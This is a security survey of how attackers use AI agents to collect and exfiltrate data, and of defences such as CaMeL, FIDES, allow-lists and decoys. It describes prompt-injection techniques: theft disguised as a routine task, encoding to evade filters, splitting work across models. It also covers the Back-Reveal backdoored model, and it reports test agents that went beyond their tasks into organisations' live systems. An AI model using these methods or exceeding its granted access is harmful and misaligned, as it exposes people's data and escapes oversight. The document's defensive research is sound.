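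The 55.9% also covers two different uses of AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier version of the same data, explains that some attackers had the model write code for a technique, while others had it carry out the technique as an agent. An attacker who only asked Claude to write a file-stealing program would probably count towards the 55.9%, even if Claude never accessed a victim's machine. Since 560 of the accounts developed malware, such requests may account for a large part of the figure. It is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of these accounts that had an agent collect local files.

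Archiving collected data, often the last part of staging, was three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than overall. This makes sense because attackers must obtain data before they can archive it. But the difference is partly due to how risk was scored, since the score counts impact and an attacker who is archiving stolen files probably has a victim.

The highest-risk group may also have been very small. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated less than 1% of 793 accounts as high or critical risk, which is at most seven accounts. If the group had seven accounts and 12% of all accounts archived data, three archivers in the group would make archiving 3.6 times as common there as overall, and four would make it 4.8 times as common. One account could therefore produce much of the range.

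Attackers' requests changed slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Automated exfiltration rose by 6.2% and account discovery by 8.9%, while attack tool development fell by 12%. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose much more, from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI more inside victims' networks, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

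### Why these are not rates of attack

Anthropic's dataset doesn't include the total number of data thefts or the number that involved AI, so it can't be used to calculate how often attackers use AI to steal data. The 55.9% figure could be the same whether AI helped with one theft in a hundred or one in two.

The accounts are also an unusual sample. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and can ban only the attackers it detects. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably favoured those with long and varied activity, which would raise the share that asked for help with any given technique. An account doesn't always correspond to one attacker or one attack. GTG-1002 spread its work across many accounts, and a single account can be used against several victims. Some of the attackers who asked for help with collecting data presumably never obtained any.

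### Evidence from Verizon and Talos

Verizon's analysis of attackers' AI use relies on Anthropic's data, so it does not independently confirm the 55.9% figure. But Verizon also examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, and its records of those breaches offer a check on whether heavy use of AI leads to more successful attacks.

Phishing made up 44% of AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. Yet Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that phishing's share of breaches was 16%, the same as a year earlier. AI may have made little difference to phishing's success against organisations, although the share would also have stayed the same if phishing and other kinds of breach had grown at the same pace. There is no similar comparison for data collection, and the breach records end before the more automated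 intrusions of 2026.

Verizon also found that the AI-assisted techniques were mostly well documented. For the median observation, MITRE already listed 55 malicious programs or hacking tools that used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. A company that can already detect unexpected archives or mass file reads therefore doesn't need an entirely new method to detect AI-assisted theft, but it may have to react faster.

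Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs and other files that attackers had left on machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI company noticing the attacker, and it covers several companies' models. However, it consists of individual cases, so it can't show how often attackers use AI to collect data. Like the chats that Gambit studied, it also over-represents careless attackers.

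Two of the cases differ in whether AI helped write the collection tool or collected the data itself, but a count based on ATT&CK techniques could easily treat them as the same kind of AI use. In the first, an operator who was probably a French speaker used AI mainly to help write programs that broke into web servers and copied passwords, settings and source code. Talos found output from 54 targets. In the second, a Spanish-speaking operator set up an AI agent that attacked apps inside the messaging service Telegram. The agent itself copied one app's database, which held data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

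Talos's cases support Anthropic's general finding that attackers use AI to collect data, and show that they also use other companies' models to do so. The cases cannot show whether 55.9% is typical.

### What Spain and India have reported

*Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a 14 September 2026 post by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), describes the first breach notified to the AEPD in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. The agent, which used a well-known language model, searched for weaknesses, logged in and then found flaws in the application that let it change personal data and access invoices.

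The agency has confirmed that it received this notification, but not that the account is correct. The information came from the affected organisation, which may not be able to tell from its logs whether an attacker used AI. The agency still had to analyse the information. It cautioned that one notification does not establish a statistical trend, but called the case a significant sign that the risk was no longer theoretical.

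In *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, Muncaster (2026) infers from the agency's wording that an attacker deliberately used the AI agent. The phrase "data theft" in the headline goes a little beyond the agency's account, which described access to invoices and changes to personal data but did not say that anyone had copied any data.

India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a critical warning on 15 October about two kinds of incident. In the first, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations had noticed.

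CERT-In describes the agent as the attacker in both kinds of incident, but nobody had set out to steal the records in these first cases, so they were not thefts in the usual sense. They still show that an agent can collect confidential data without the owner knowing. Agents also found and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. An organisation that had noticed the first intrusion could have prevented this reuse.

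In the second kind, criminals used open-source agent tools to attack Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found this campaign through its own investigations, so the evidence does not depend on AI companies' disclosures. The tools cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours, and victims that had only partly fixed their weaknesses were attacked again within days. CERT-In did not equate final impact with data theft, so these times do not measure how quickly agents collect data.

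All these incidents involved familiar weaknesses. *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026) lists credentials and keys left in source code, configuration files and the histories of public repositories. Removing these secrets would have helped whether a person, a script or an agent was searching for them.

### What an AI provider can see and block

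When an attacker uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider receives everything the model reads and writes. The provider may therefore notice an intrusion that the victim missed, as the Indian disclosures show. It can also compare accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

Anthropic looks for misuse with classifiers and with probes, which detect it from a model's internal activity rather than its text. Guru and colleagues used their findings to extend both to more of the behaviour associated with high-risk accounts. Account bans usually come after some of the damage is done, so Anthropic's most capable models also have safeguards that block individual requests, including requests for mass data exfiltration.

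A provider can block an agent's requests partway through a task, because every tool result goes back to the model. If an agent is copying 40 database tables one at a time, a block at the fifth could protect most of the data. But if the model writes a script that copies all 40, the attacker can run it without contacting the provider again. The French-speaking operator's programs could keep collecting data this way.

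The provider also has to distinguish theft from ordinary work. An administrator moving a company's records to a new server may make almost the same request as a thief. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day and 100 of them involve data theft. A classifier that catches 95% of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions would stop 95 thefts and about 10,000 legitimate sessions, so the provider cannot simply block everything that looks suspicious. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals continue work its safeguards might otherwise stop.

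Anthropic claims only that the safeguards detect and block "some of the activities" found in the study. Talos is more pessimistic, reporting that most of the operators it studied got models to comply without sophisticated tricks, often just by claiming to have permission. Its sample may exaggerate the problem, because attackers who give up after a refusal leave less evidence for researchers to find, and some of the logs may predate the newest safeguards.

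Attackers can also divide a theft into harmless-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did. Talos examined a toolkit, Hephaestus, that did this with more than a dozen specialised agents. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect such patterns across many steps. That should help when all the steps run through Anthropic, but less when an attacker divides the work between different companies' models, as the intruder in Mexico did with Claude Code and GPT-4.1.

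### When attackers run the model themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computer. When an attacker does this, the developer has no requests to inspect and no account to ban. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but other people can retrain it to comply and share the altered version.

Attackers can get around a refusal by switching models. When one model objected to looking for weaknesses in a Telegram app, the Spanish-speaking operator in Talos's study switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. The first model's provider could have seen and refused the attempt, but could not have seen the theft that followed.

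Open-source agent tools can use commercial models as well as open-weight ones. The criminals in CERT-In's warning could have connected their tools to a commercial model, whose provider could then have seen the requests. Some companies also host open-weight models for customers and can monitor how they are used. Requests are completely hidden from providers only when attackers run the model on hardware they control.

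This also limits what future studies of banned accounts can show. If better safeguards push attackers towards models they run themselves, the number of banned accounts could fall while thefts continue to rise. Investigators would then depend more on victims' logs and on files that attackers leave behind.

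## Tests of defences against data theft by agents

A company controls the software around its own agents, even when an attacker runs a model on private hardware that the model's provider cannot monitor. Researchers have tested several ways to build that software to prevent an agent that reads hostile text from handing data to a thief. The most reliable designs limit what the agent can do with data instead of depending on recognising an attack, but they also tend to stop the agent from finishing some of its ordinary work.

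### An agent with one secret

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes an August experiment in which an agent held a secret token while it summarised a web page. The agent could either finish the task or send data to a web address, and its instructions allowed it to send the token to only one trusted address. The token was fake, and the sending tool only recorded what the agent tried to send. In each trial, the researchers ran the agent once on a clean page and once on a page containing an attacker's instructions. They counted a theft only if the agent kept the token safe on the clean page and leaked it on the attacker's page.

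Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open-weight models, with 20 trials per attack for the main models and 10 for the others. GPT-4o resisted ten openly worded kinds of attack in all 200 trials. When they reworded the theft to look like a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials (40%). A repeat of the test gave 51 leaks (32%), so small differences between the results mean little.

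These rates are weak evidence about the agents people use now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and similar attacks failed in all 48 valid trials against the ChatGPT product, which adds its own protections. The comparison of defences is more useful, because some of them should work even if an attacker can easily fool the model.

### Which defences stopped the theft

Rahman and Kim compared the defences on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the reworded attacks. With no defence, the model leaked the token in 21.2% of trials. With channel separation, which puts the web page in its own marked part of the input, it leaked the token in 38.8%. SecAlign, a version of the model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in that part, leaked it in 32.5%.

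These percentages correspond to 17, 31 and 26 leaks in 80 trials. They don't show that the two defences made theft more likely, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs can differ by about 13 percentage points. But neither defence came close to stopping the attacks. The researchers had probably set up SecAlign correctly, because it blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the undefended model obeyed it every time. SecAlign apparently hadn't learned to resist instructions that resemble part of the task.

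Two other defences reduced theft to 0%. One was a destination allow-list, and the other split the agent into a planner, which chose the tool call without seeing the web page, and a reader, which summarised the page but had no access to the token. A hostile page could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the reader leak the token. The split agent produced an adequate summary in nine of ten clean trials. Summarising suits this design, though, because the planner doesn't need to know what the page contains.

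Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both zeros follow largely from the test's setup. They counted a leak when the token went anywhere except the trusted address, and the allow-list blocks exactly those transfers. The result confirms that the design works as intended, but it can't show how easily a real company could write the list.

The researchers also tried software that searched outgoing data for the token, much as a DLP rule would. On GPT-4o, attacks that had the agent encode the token first succeeded in 56.7% of trials without this check and 50% with it. Adding decoders for those encodings stopped the thefts, but tokens in an encoding the researchers had not prepared for got through every time. An allow-list avoids this problem because it does not depend on the content.

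### What an allow-list needs to specify

An allow-list works best outside the model, in the software that executes tool calls or in the company's network equipment. It then applies regardless of the reason the agent gives for sending the data.

A list of approved services is often too broad to prevent theft. In both the Claude Cowork and EchoLeak attacks, data left through approved destinations. Where it can, a company should therefore approve particular accounts or recipients rather than whole services, and check whether an approved address forwards requests elsewhere. For example, an agent that needs cloud storage should be able to reach the company's own account but not every account at the same provider.

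Even a precise list cannot block a theft that stays inside one database, as in the Supabase demonstration. A list also treats all data alike. A payroll provider should receive salaries but not source code, yet a list that permits sending data to the provider permits both. To tell them apart, the software has to track where the data came from, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

### How CaMeL sends the meeting notes

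*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which combines information-flow control with a split between two models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data but cannot call tools (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026).

Suppose Marta, a project manager, tells her agent, "Send the meeting notes to Ana." CaMeL could handle the request as follows:

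1. The privileged model reads Marta's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, looks up Ana's address and sends the notes there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the file tool returns the notes, the interpreter records where they came from and who may receive them. In this case, Marta, Ana and their colleague Ben have access to the file.
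3. If Ana's address appears only in an old email, the program gives that email to the quarantined model, which returns the address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
4. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks its policy. The company might require every recipient to have access to the file. Ana does, so the interpreter sends the message.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger, the privileged model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step that would carry it out. A false address for Ana in the old email is more dangerous, because the quarantined model might return it and the program would use it. The policy stops this theft because the false address does not belong to anyone with access to the notes.

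The policy would also stop Marta from sending the notes to a new colleague who does not yet have access. She could share the file first or approve an exception, but the agent could not finish the task alone.

### How FIDES handles the same request

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. Software outside the model gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

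FIDES treats Marta's request as trusted and the notes as untrusted, because Ben may have pasted in text from anywhere. If the model read the notes, all its later decisions would count as untrusted too. FIDES therefore stores the notes in a variable, a named container, and shows the model only the variable's name. The model calls the email tool with Ana's address and the variable's name, and the software inserts the text.

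One policy then requires that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send the message, and another requires that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. Marta's request satisfies both, so the email is sent.

If Marta asks for a summary instead, FIDES gives the notes to a separate model with no tools, and the summary keeps the notes' labels. The restrictions therefore still apply to paraphrased text, which a DLP rule that looks for particular wording would miss. If she wants the notes sent only when they mention the budget, the separate model can be limited to answering yes or no. A company may decide to let the main model act on that answer because one word leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions, although malicious notes could still cause a wrong answer.

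When FIDES combines documents, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Marta adds salaries that only she and a finance officer can see, Ana can no longer receive the combined document. During staging, each file that an attacker has the agent add to a collection therefore either reduces the number of permitted recipients or leaves it unchanged. The rule would also have stopped the Supabase theft if somebody had labelled the token table as closed to customers and the ticket thread as open to them.

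FIDES does not track everything an outsider could infer. If an agent sends a harmless message only when a salary exceeds some amount, the message reveals that the salary is above that amount, even though it doesn't contain the salary. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking all such inferences would make the agent nearly useless. Garby and colleagues found related gaps in CaMeL and closed them in an agent built on software with a machine-checked proof.

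### What AgentDojo measures

Both designs have been through AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to test agents under attack. It covers office work, the chat program Slack, travel booking and banking. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment also has several attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

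(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security tests.

After each run, fixed programs check the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either agent after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misclassified. The policies therefore provided the security guarantee, and hiding data in variables let the agent complete more tasks with the policies on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

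| Environment | Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 20 | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

When the results are weighted by number of tasks, the basic agent completed about 79 of the 97 tasks without policies and 40 with them. FIDES completed about 50, about 29 fewer than the unprotected agent. Some of these losses came from GPT-4o's errors in handling variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Other losses were deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

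Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the number of banking tasks it completed by a similar share when Garby and colleagues ran it on two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times per model, with policies off and again with them on. With policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 18 with each model. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with policies on runs from about 11% to 64%.

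No attack succeeded in the 588 completed security tests with CaMeL's policies on, but only five succeeded in 622 with them off. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from the split between the two models and the models' own resistance. The policies stopped the last few thefts but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. They may still be worth using for an agent that handles payroll, since a determined attacker would look for the cases that the split does not cover.

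Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules throughout. Its planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has read anything hostile. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from doesn't help much when the user has told the agent to trust that source.

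AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wordings, but a real attacker can keep trying new ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a second model revised based on how well earlier versions had worked. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the revised attacks got past it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points but let through 7.7% of the revised attacks on GPT-4o mini.

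Attacks also succeeded more often when a request let outside content determine the action, as when a user told the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. People tend to want agents for this kind of loosely specified work. Wang and colleagues argue that many benchmarks include too few such tasks, which makes defences that keep the planner from reading outside content look better than they are. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and fast responses.

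### Work on the lost tasks

Much of the follow-up research tries to recover those tasks without weakening the policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans. Using the model o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as much human intervention. This is probably a good trade, given the approval fatigue that Supabase warned about.

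*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a November survey, describes APPA, a July defence that lets an agent continue in an isolated branch after a policy blocks an action, under rules that still restrict the data. The survey also covers multi-CaMeL, which extends CaMeL to groups of agents by passing instructions and data between them through separate channels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the October paper that introduced multi-CaMeL, found that developers must document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. This takes little work for a stable set of tools, but more for a company whose employees keep adding connectors.

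Coding agents pose another difficulty because one command can read hundreds of files and open a network connection. *Flowsh* (November 2026) extends information-flow control to the command line by monitoring which files and network connections a command actually uses. A similar check might have stopped the Antigravity agent from reading the excluded credentials file.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied label creep, the tendency of sensitive labels to spread until they restrict much of an agent's work. They simulated more than 9,000 tasks without a language model. An agent that received sensitive data passed the label on with everything it later shared. Direct connections between agents reduced the spread, because fewer agents handled data they did not need. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive,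 sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of calls marked sensitive by about five percentage points compared with the best layout. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread.

Even the best layout could not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a safe way to remove labels. They counted calls that a policy might block, not tasks that failed, so label creep may disrupt less work than their results suggest. Removing labels would also give attackers a new target. For example, if an agent is allowed to remove a label after deleting names from a document, somebody has to check that the remaining details do not identify anyone.

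### Who writes the policies

*SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on individually written tool policies being both correct and complete. If a company writes a careful rule for email but forgets calendar invitations, an agent could still send data to an outsider in the text of an invitation.

A few added rules can be enough to stop attacks when defenders know what they need to protect. *LivePI* (2026) reports that adding seven custom rules to a set of built-in policies reduced attack success to 0% in its tests. But the researchers knew which wallets, email accounts and private files their test environment contained. A large company may have hundreds of tools and no complete list of its sensitive data.

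Even with a correct policy, the labels can be wrong. The easiest way to label a file is to copy its existing permissions. If somebody once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, its label will allow every employee to receive it. The agent could then send it to any employee's account, including one that an intruder controls, without breaking a rule. Companies need to clean up old permissions before they can rely on labels based on them.

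FIDES also assumes that the user is honest. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, and one version of their policies lets a trusted request override the limits on who may read the data. An employee who wants to steal customer records could ask the agent for them. A stricter version would refuse to email the records to an outsider, but the employee could still have the agent display them and copy them from the screen. An intruder with a stolen login, or malware like that in the Nx attack, could exploit the same trust. To defend against these attackers, the company has to limit what each user can read through the agent and watch for unusual requests.

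### Back-Reveal and the tampered model

Most of these defences also assume that the model itself has not been trained to steal data. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei tested an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the attacker trains an open-weight model to steal data and publishes it for download as a specialist assistant. The model works normally until a user's question contains ordinary terms from a subject the attacker has chosen, such as live streaming or dementia care. It then reads what the agent has stored about the user, including names and contact details, and sends it to the attacker's server hidden in what looks like a routine search request.

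The researchers tampered with three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and used made-up user data. In every configuration, the models attempted the theft on more than 94% of the 1,000 triggering questions. On ordinary questions, they did so at most 1.2% of the time, and their scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. A company that tried out such a model before adopting it would probably not notice the tampering.

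A filter that looks for hostile instructions in incoming text misses this theft because the user's question is genuine and the instruction to steal is in the model's parameters. Zhang and Pei tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which inspected the text that the search returned, after the data had already left in the request. When the attacker's replies contained only relevant information, nearly 99% or more passed. Replies that subtly encouraged the user to reveal more passed 81% to 87% of the time.

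Those replies let the attacker build a profile over several turns. Zhang and Pei estimate that the attacker would obtain about 7.8 of 10 personal details from a fully cooperative user in five turns, but 0.8 if each turn had only a 25% chance of keeping the conversation and the trigger going. They calculated both figures from the success rates of the separate steps, so these figures are weaker evidence than the 94%.

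Back-Reveal misuses approved tools, but it still needs to reach the attacker's server, so a strict allow-list for search requests should stop it. Zhang and Pei also recommend inspecting the contents of outgoing tool calls, requiring explicit permission before an agent can both read private memory and contact an outside server, and checking where a model came from. They did not test these measures. Information-flow control might work too, because the labels and policies are kept outside the model. If the company labels stored memory as readable only by the user, the software should keep it out of search requests even if the model is malicious. The policy must treat a search as sending data, which is easy to overlook because a search looks like reading it.

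### One secret or thousands of records

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent leaks one piece of information or takes one forbidden action. Rahman and Kim's agent had one token and made one decision, so the test could not show what happens when an agent sends a secret in parts over several calls. Some of AgentDojo's attacker goals take up to 20 steps, but the result is still a yes or no, so an agent that leaks one security code counts the same as one that leaks everything the attacker wanted.

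*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) breaks down the results of a public Microsoft contest in more detail. Across about 460,000 attempts to attack an email assistant, defences caught almost half after the assistant had retrieved the message. Another 47% got past the defences but did not make the assistant use a tool. Only 0.72% succeeded completely, by making it send the right content to the right address. The breakdown shows where attacks fail, but the goal is still to make the assistant send one email, and the results do not show how much data an agent could have gathered first.

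A test with one secret can miss problems that arise when an agent steals many records. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks each tool call separately and has no general way to state rules about a whole run. A policy might approve 3,000 requests for one customer's record each, because each request is acceptable alone. A limit on the number of records retrieved in the whole task would catch this, but the software would have to keep count. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could be extended to check the history of a run, though they did not test this.

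AgentDojo would give the same score to a defence that blocks an agent's first unnecessary read and one that blocks only the final email. In the second case, the agent may already have saved 3,000 customer records to a shared folder, where a later intruder could find them. A better test of collection could give an agent a simulated company with several thousand customer records and count how many it reads, how many it gathers in one place and how many leave the company.

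## What the cases share and where they could have been stopped

The actual attacks and demonstrations are more useful than most benchmarks for finding where a company could intervene, because each took several steps. The last column of the table lists the earliest control that would probably have stopped each one. For the intrusions, this is partly a guess, because it is not always clear from the published accounts how the attackers got in.

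| Case | Who steered the agent | Identity used | What it read | Staging place | Exit | Earliest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase ticket | Outsider, by support ticket | service_role database account | Token table | Ticket thread | Ticket page | No access to the token table |
| TrendAI ticket test | Outsider, by support ticket | Agent's database account | Token table | Ticket comments | Ticket page | No access to the token table |
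| Copilot Studio replica | Outsider, by email | Agent's own connections | Account file, customer records | Body of a reply | Email | Email to company addresses only |
| EchoLeak | Outsider, by email | Employee's access | Documents Copilot retrieved | Model context | Image address | No external email in Copilot's sources |
| ReLeak, document route | Outsider, by email | Employee's access | Documents Copilot retrieved | File in company cloud storage | Link that Microsoft's servers followed | No external email in Copilot's sources |
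| Back-Reveal experiment | Publisher of a tampered model | Agent's own connections | Stored user details | Model context | Search request | Check on the model's origin |
| Nx malware | Malware on the developer's computer | Developer's account | Local files | Temporary file, then GitHub | Public repository | Two-day delay on new packages |
| GTG-1002 | Intruders | Stolen logins | Internal databases | Local files | Route unpublished | Logins tied to known devices |
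| Mexican government | Intruder | Stolen logins and keys | Server settings, public records | Unclear | Unclear | Patching, stricter handling of credentials |
| Suspected Gentlemen affiliate | Intruder | Account able to make backups | Company databases | Compressed dumps | Direct copy | Backup rights for the backup service only |
| Theft from 200 customers of a software provider | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Access inside the provider | Customer data, login tokens | Unpublished | Unpublished | Separation between customers |
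| Salesloft Drift | Thief, apparently without an agent | Drift's OAuth tokens | Support cases | Results of a bulk job | API download | Tokens tied to Drift's addresses |

Most of the controls in the last column take effect before the agent has read anything valuable. The exceptions are the limit on backup rights, which takes effect only at staging, and the limit on email, which takes effect only when the agent tries to send a message. None of the controls has to detect sensitive data as it leaves.

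These thefts look easier to prevent in hindsight than they were. A company that had denied its agent access to the token table would have stopped the attack in that ticket, but an attacker might use the next ticket to request customers' addresses, which the agent needs. Companies therefore also need a way to detect thefts that their permissions allow.

### Whose agent did the collecting

In the ticket and email attacks, the agent belonged to the victim. The outsider had no access of their own, so they could steal only data that the agent had permission to access, and only if the agent had a channel for sending it to them. Defences against prompt injection also help by making the agent less likely to follow the outsider's instructions.

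Those defences do nothing against an intruder who brings their own agent. The intruder gives it instructions openly, so there is no hidden text to detect, and the victim has no control over the model or its settings. The loss depends on which logins the intruder can steal, what data those accounts can reach and whether anybody notices. These are matters of ordinary access control and monitoring, so the Drift theft belongs in the table even though the thief apparently used no agent.

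The Nx attack and Back-Reveal fall between the two. In both, the agent belonged to the victim, but the theft did not depend on hidden text in a web page or document, so a filter for injected instructions would have had nothing to catch. Injection defences are therefore relevant only when the agent belongs to the victim and the attack depends on hidden text that the agent reads.

In August 2026, Willison recommended running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping home directories and keys out of their reach. A sandbox does not depend on a classifier's judgement, which failed twice in the attack on Claude that Willison was discussing. Auto mode's classifier let a malicious process start and, after Claude detected the compromise, blocked the command that would have stopped it.

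### What staging leaves behind

Staging gives a defender another chance to stop the theft because the data stays in one place for a while before it is sent out. How long it stays and what traces appear in the logs depend on where it is staged.

Data held in the model's context leaves the least evidence. An agent can read 40 customer records and email them to an outsider without writing a file, because its software can keep the records in memory between the two tool calls.

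The query and the email may still appear in logs, but PostgreSQL logs ordinary queries only if an administrator turns this on, and EchoLeak sent no email. A saved conversation, if the product keeps one, may then be the only full record of what the agent gathered.

A ticket or document is easier to investigate. The system usually records which account wrote the text and when, and the text remains until somebody deletes it, so the victim can work out what the attacker saw. But the victim gets little warning. The write looks routine, and in the ticket attacks the outsider could read the tokens as soon as the agent had written them. ReLeak's documents leaked within eight minutes. A company would do better to search each reply for tokens before customers can see it, although an attacker could have the agent encode them.

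A local file has a creation time, and monitoring software can also record which program wrote it and which program started that program. In the Nx attack, a package installation started an AI assistant with its approval prompts turned off, which should have stood out. The inventory the malware produced was an ordinary text file, and coding assistants write files routinely.

Compressed dumps give the longest warning. They leave an entry in the backup history, use up disk space and may take hours to transfer.

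The trace left in cloud storage depends on who owns the account. If the attacker stages data in the victim's account, the provider can log the new folder or repository, the account that created it and the network address used. A new public repository is rare enough at most companies to justify an immediate alert, but an employer may not see one that malware creates in an employee's personal account. If the attacker owns the storage, the victim sees only the outgoing transfer.

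Watching for staging therefore works best against methods that most resemble older intrusions, and worst against an agent that reads and sends data within a few seconds. Defenders can gain time by monitoring data access instead. In the Drift theft, this could have given Cloudflare more than four days to respond instead of a few minutes.

### Read-volume baselines and false alarms

A read-volume baseline records how much an agent normally reads for each kind of task, so software can flag a task in which the agent reads far more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA, the American National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and their Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. It recommends behavioural baselines that trigger an alert or pause the agent, but does not estimate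 how often they would be wrong.

In an invented example, a support agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and usually reads about 5 records for each. About 1% of legitimate tickets, such as billing disputes with a long history, need more than 40. An alert set at 40 records would therefore produce about 10 false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend 50 hours a month on them. An attacker might send one malicious ticket in that time, and by then staff may have stopped checking the alerts closely.

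The company could raise an alarm only when a task reads a lot and also does something else unusual, such as writing to a new recipient. If 2% of the large legitimate tickets also met the second condition, the 300 monthly alerts would fall to 6. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because complicated tickets tend to be unusual in several ways. If 20% met it, there would still be 60 alerts a month. The company would also miss any theft in which the data left through an ordinary reply.

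Like a row limit, a volume baseline does not protect a small token table. An alert on any read of that table by the ticket agent would almost never be a false alarm, but if the agent never needs the table, the company can simply remove its access. Baselines are mainly useful for data that an agent needs in small amounts, because the same permission that lets it answer a customer's question also lets it start a bulk copy.

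Failed actions are another signal. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post, that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Failed actions may also reveal an intruder's own agent. When Claude gave GTG-1002's operators credentials that did not work, any attempt to use them would have produced failed logins on the victim's systems. Legitimate agents also make failed calls, often because they guess a column name wrong, so a failed login or a refused permission is better evidence of an attack than errors in general.

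### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record or credential that no legitimate task should need. For example, a company can add invented customers to a table and have the software that passes query results to the agent check for their names. This works even if the data never leaves the model's context, because the software checks the results before the agent receives them.

Decoys are good at catching bulk copying. Suppose 200 of the 200,000 records in a customer table are fake. A thief who copies 3,000 records at random misses every decoy with a probability of about

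(1 − 200/200,000)^3,000 ≈ 5%,

so the company has a 95% chance of noticing. If the thief takes only 50 records, the chance falls to about 5%. An agent answering a real customer's question should almost never retrieve an invented customer, so ordinary tickets cause few false alarms.

Backups and annual reports read the whole table, so the company has to exempt them. An intruder who steals the backup service's login is exempt too. The company also has to keep the fake customers out of sales totals and mailings.

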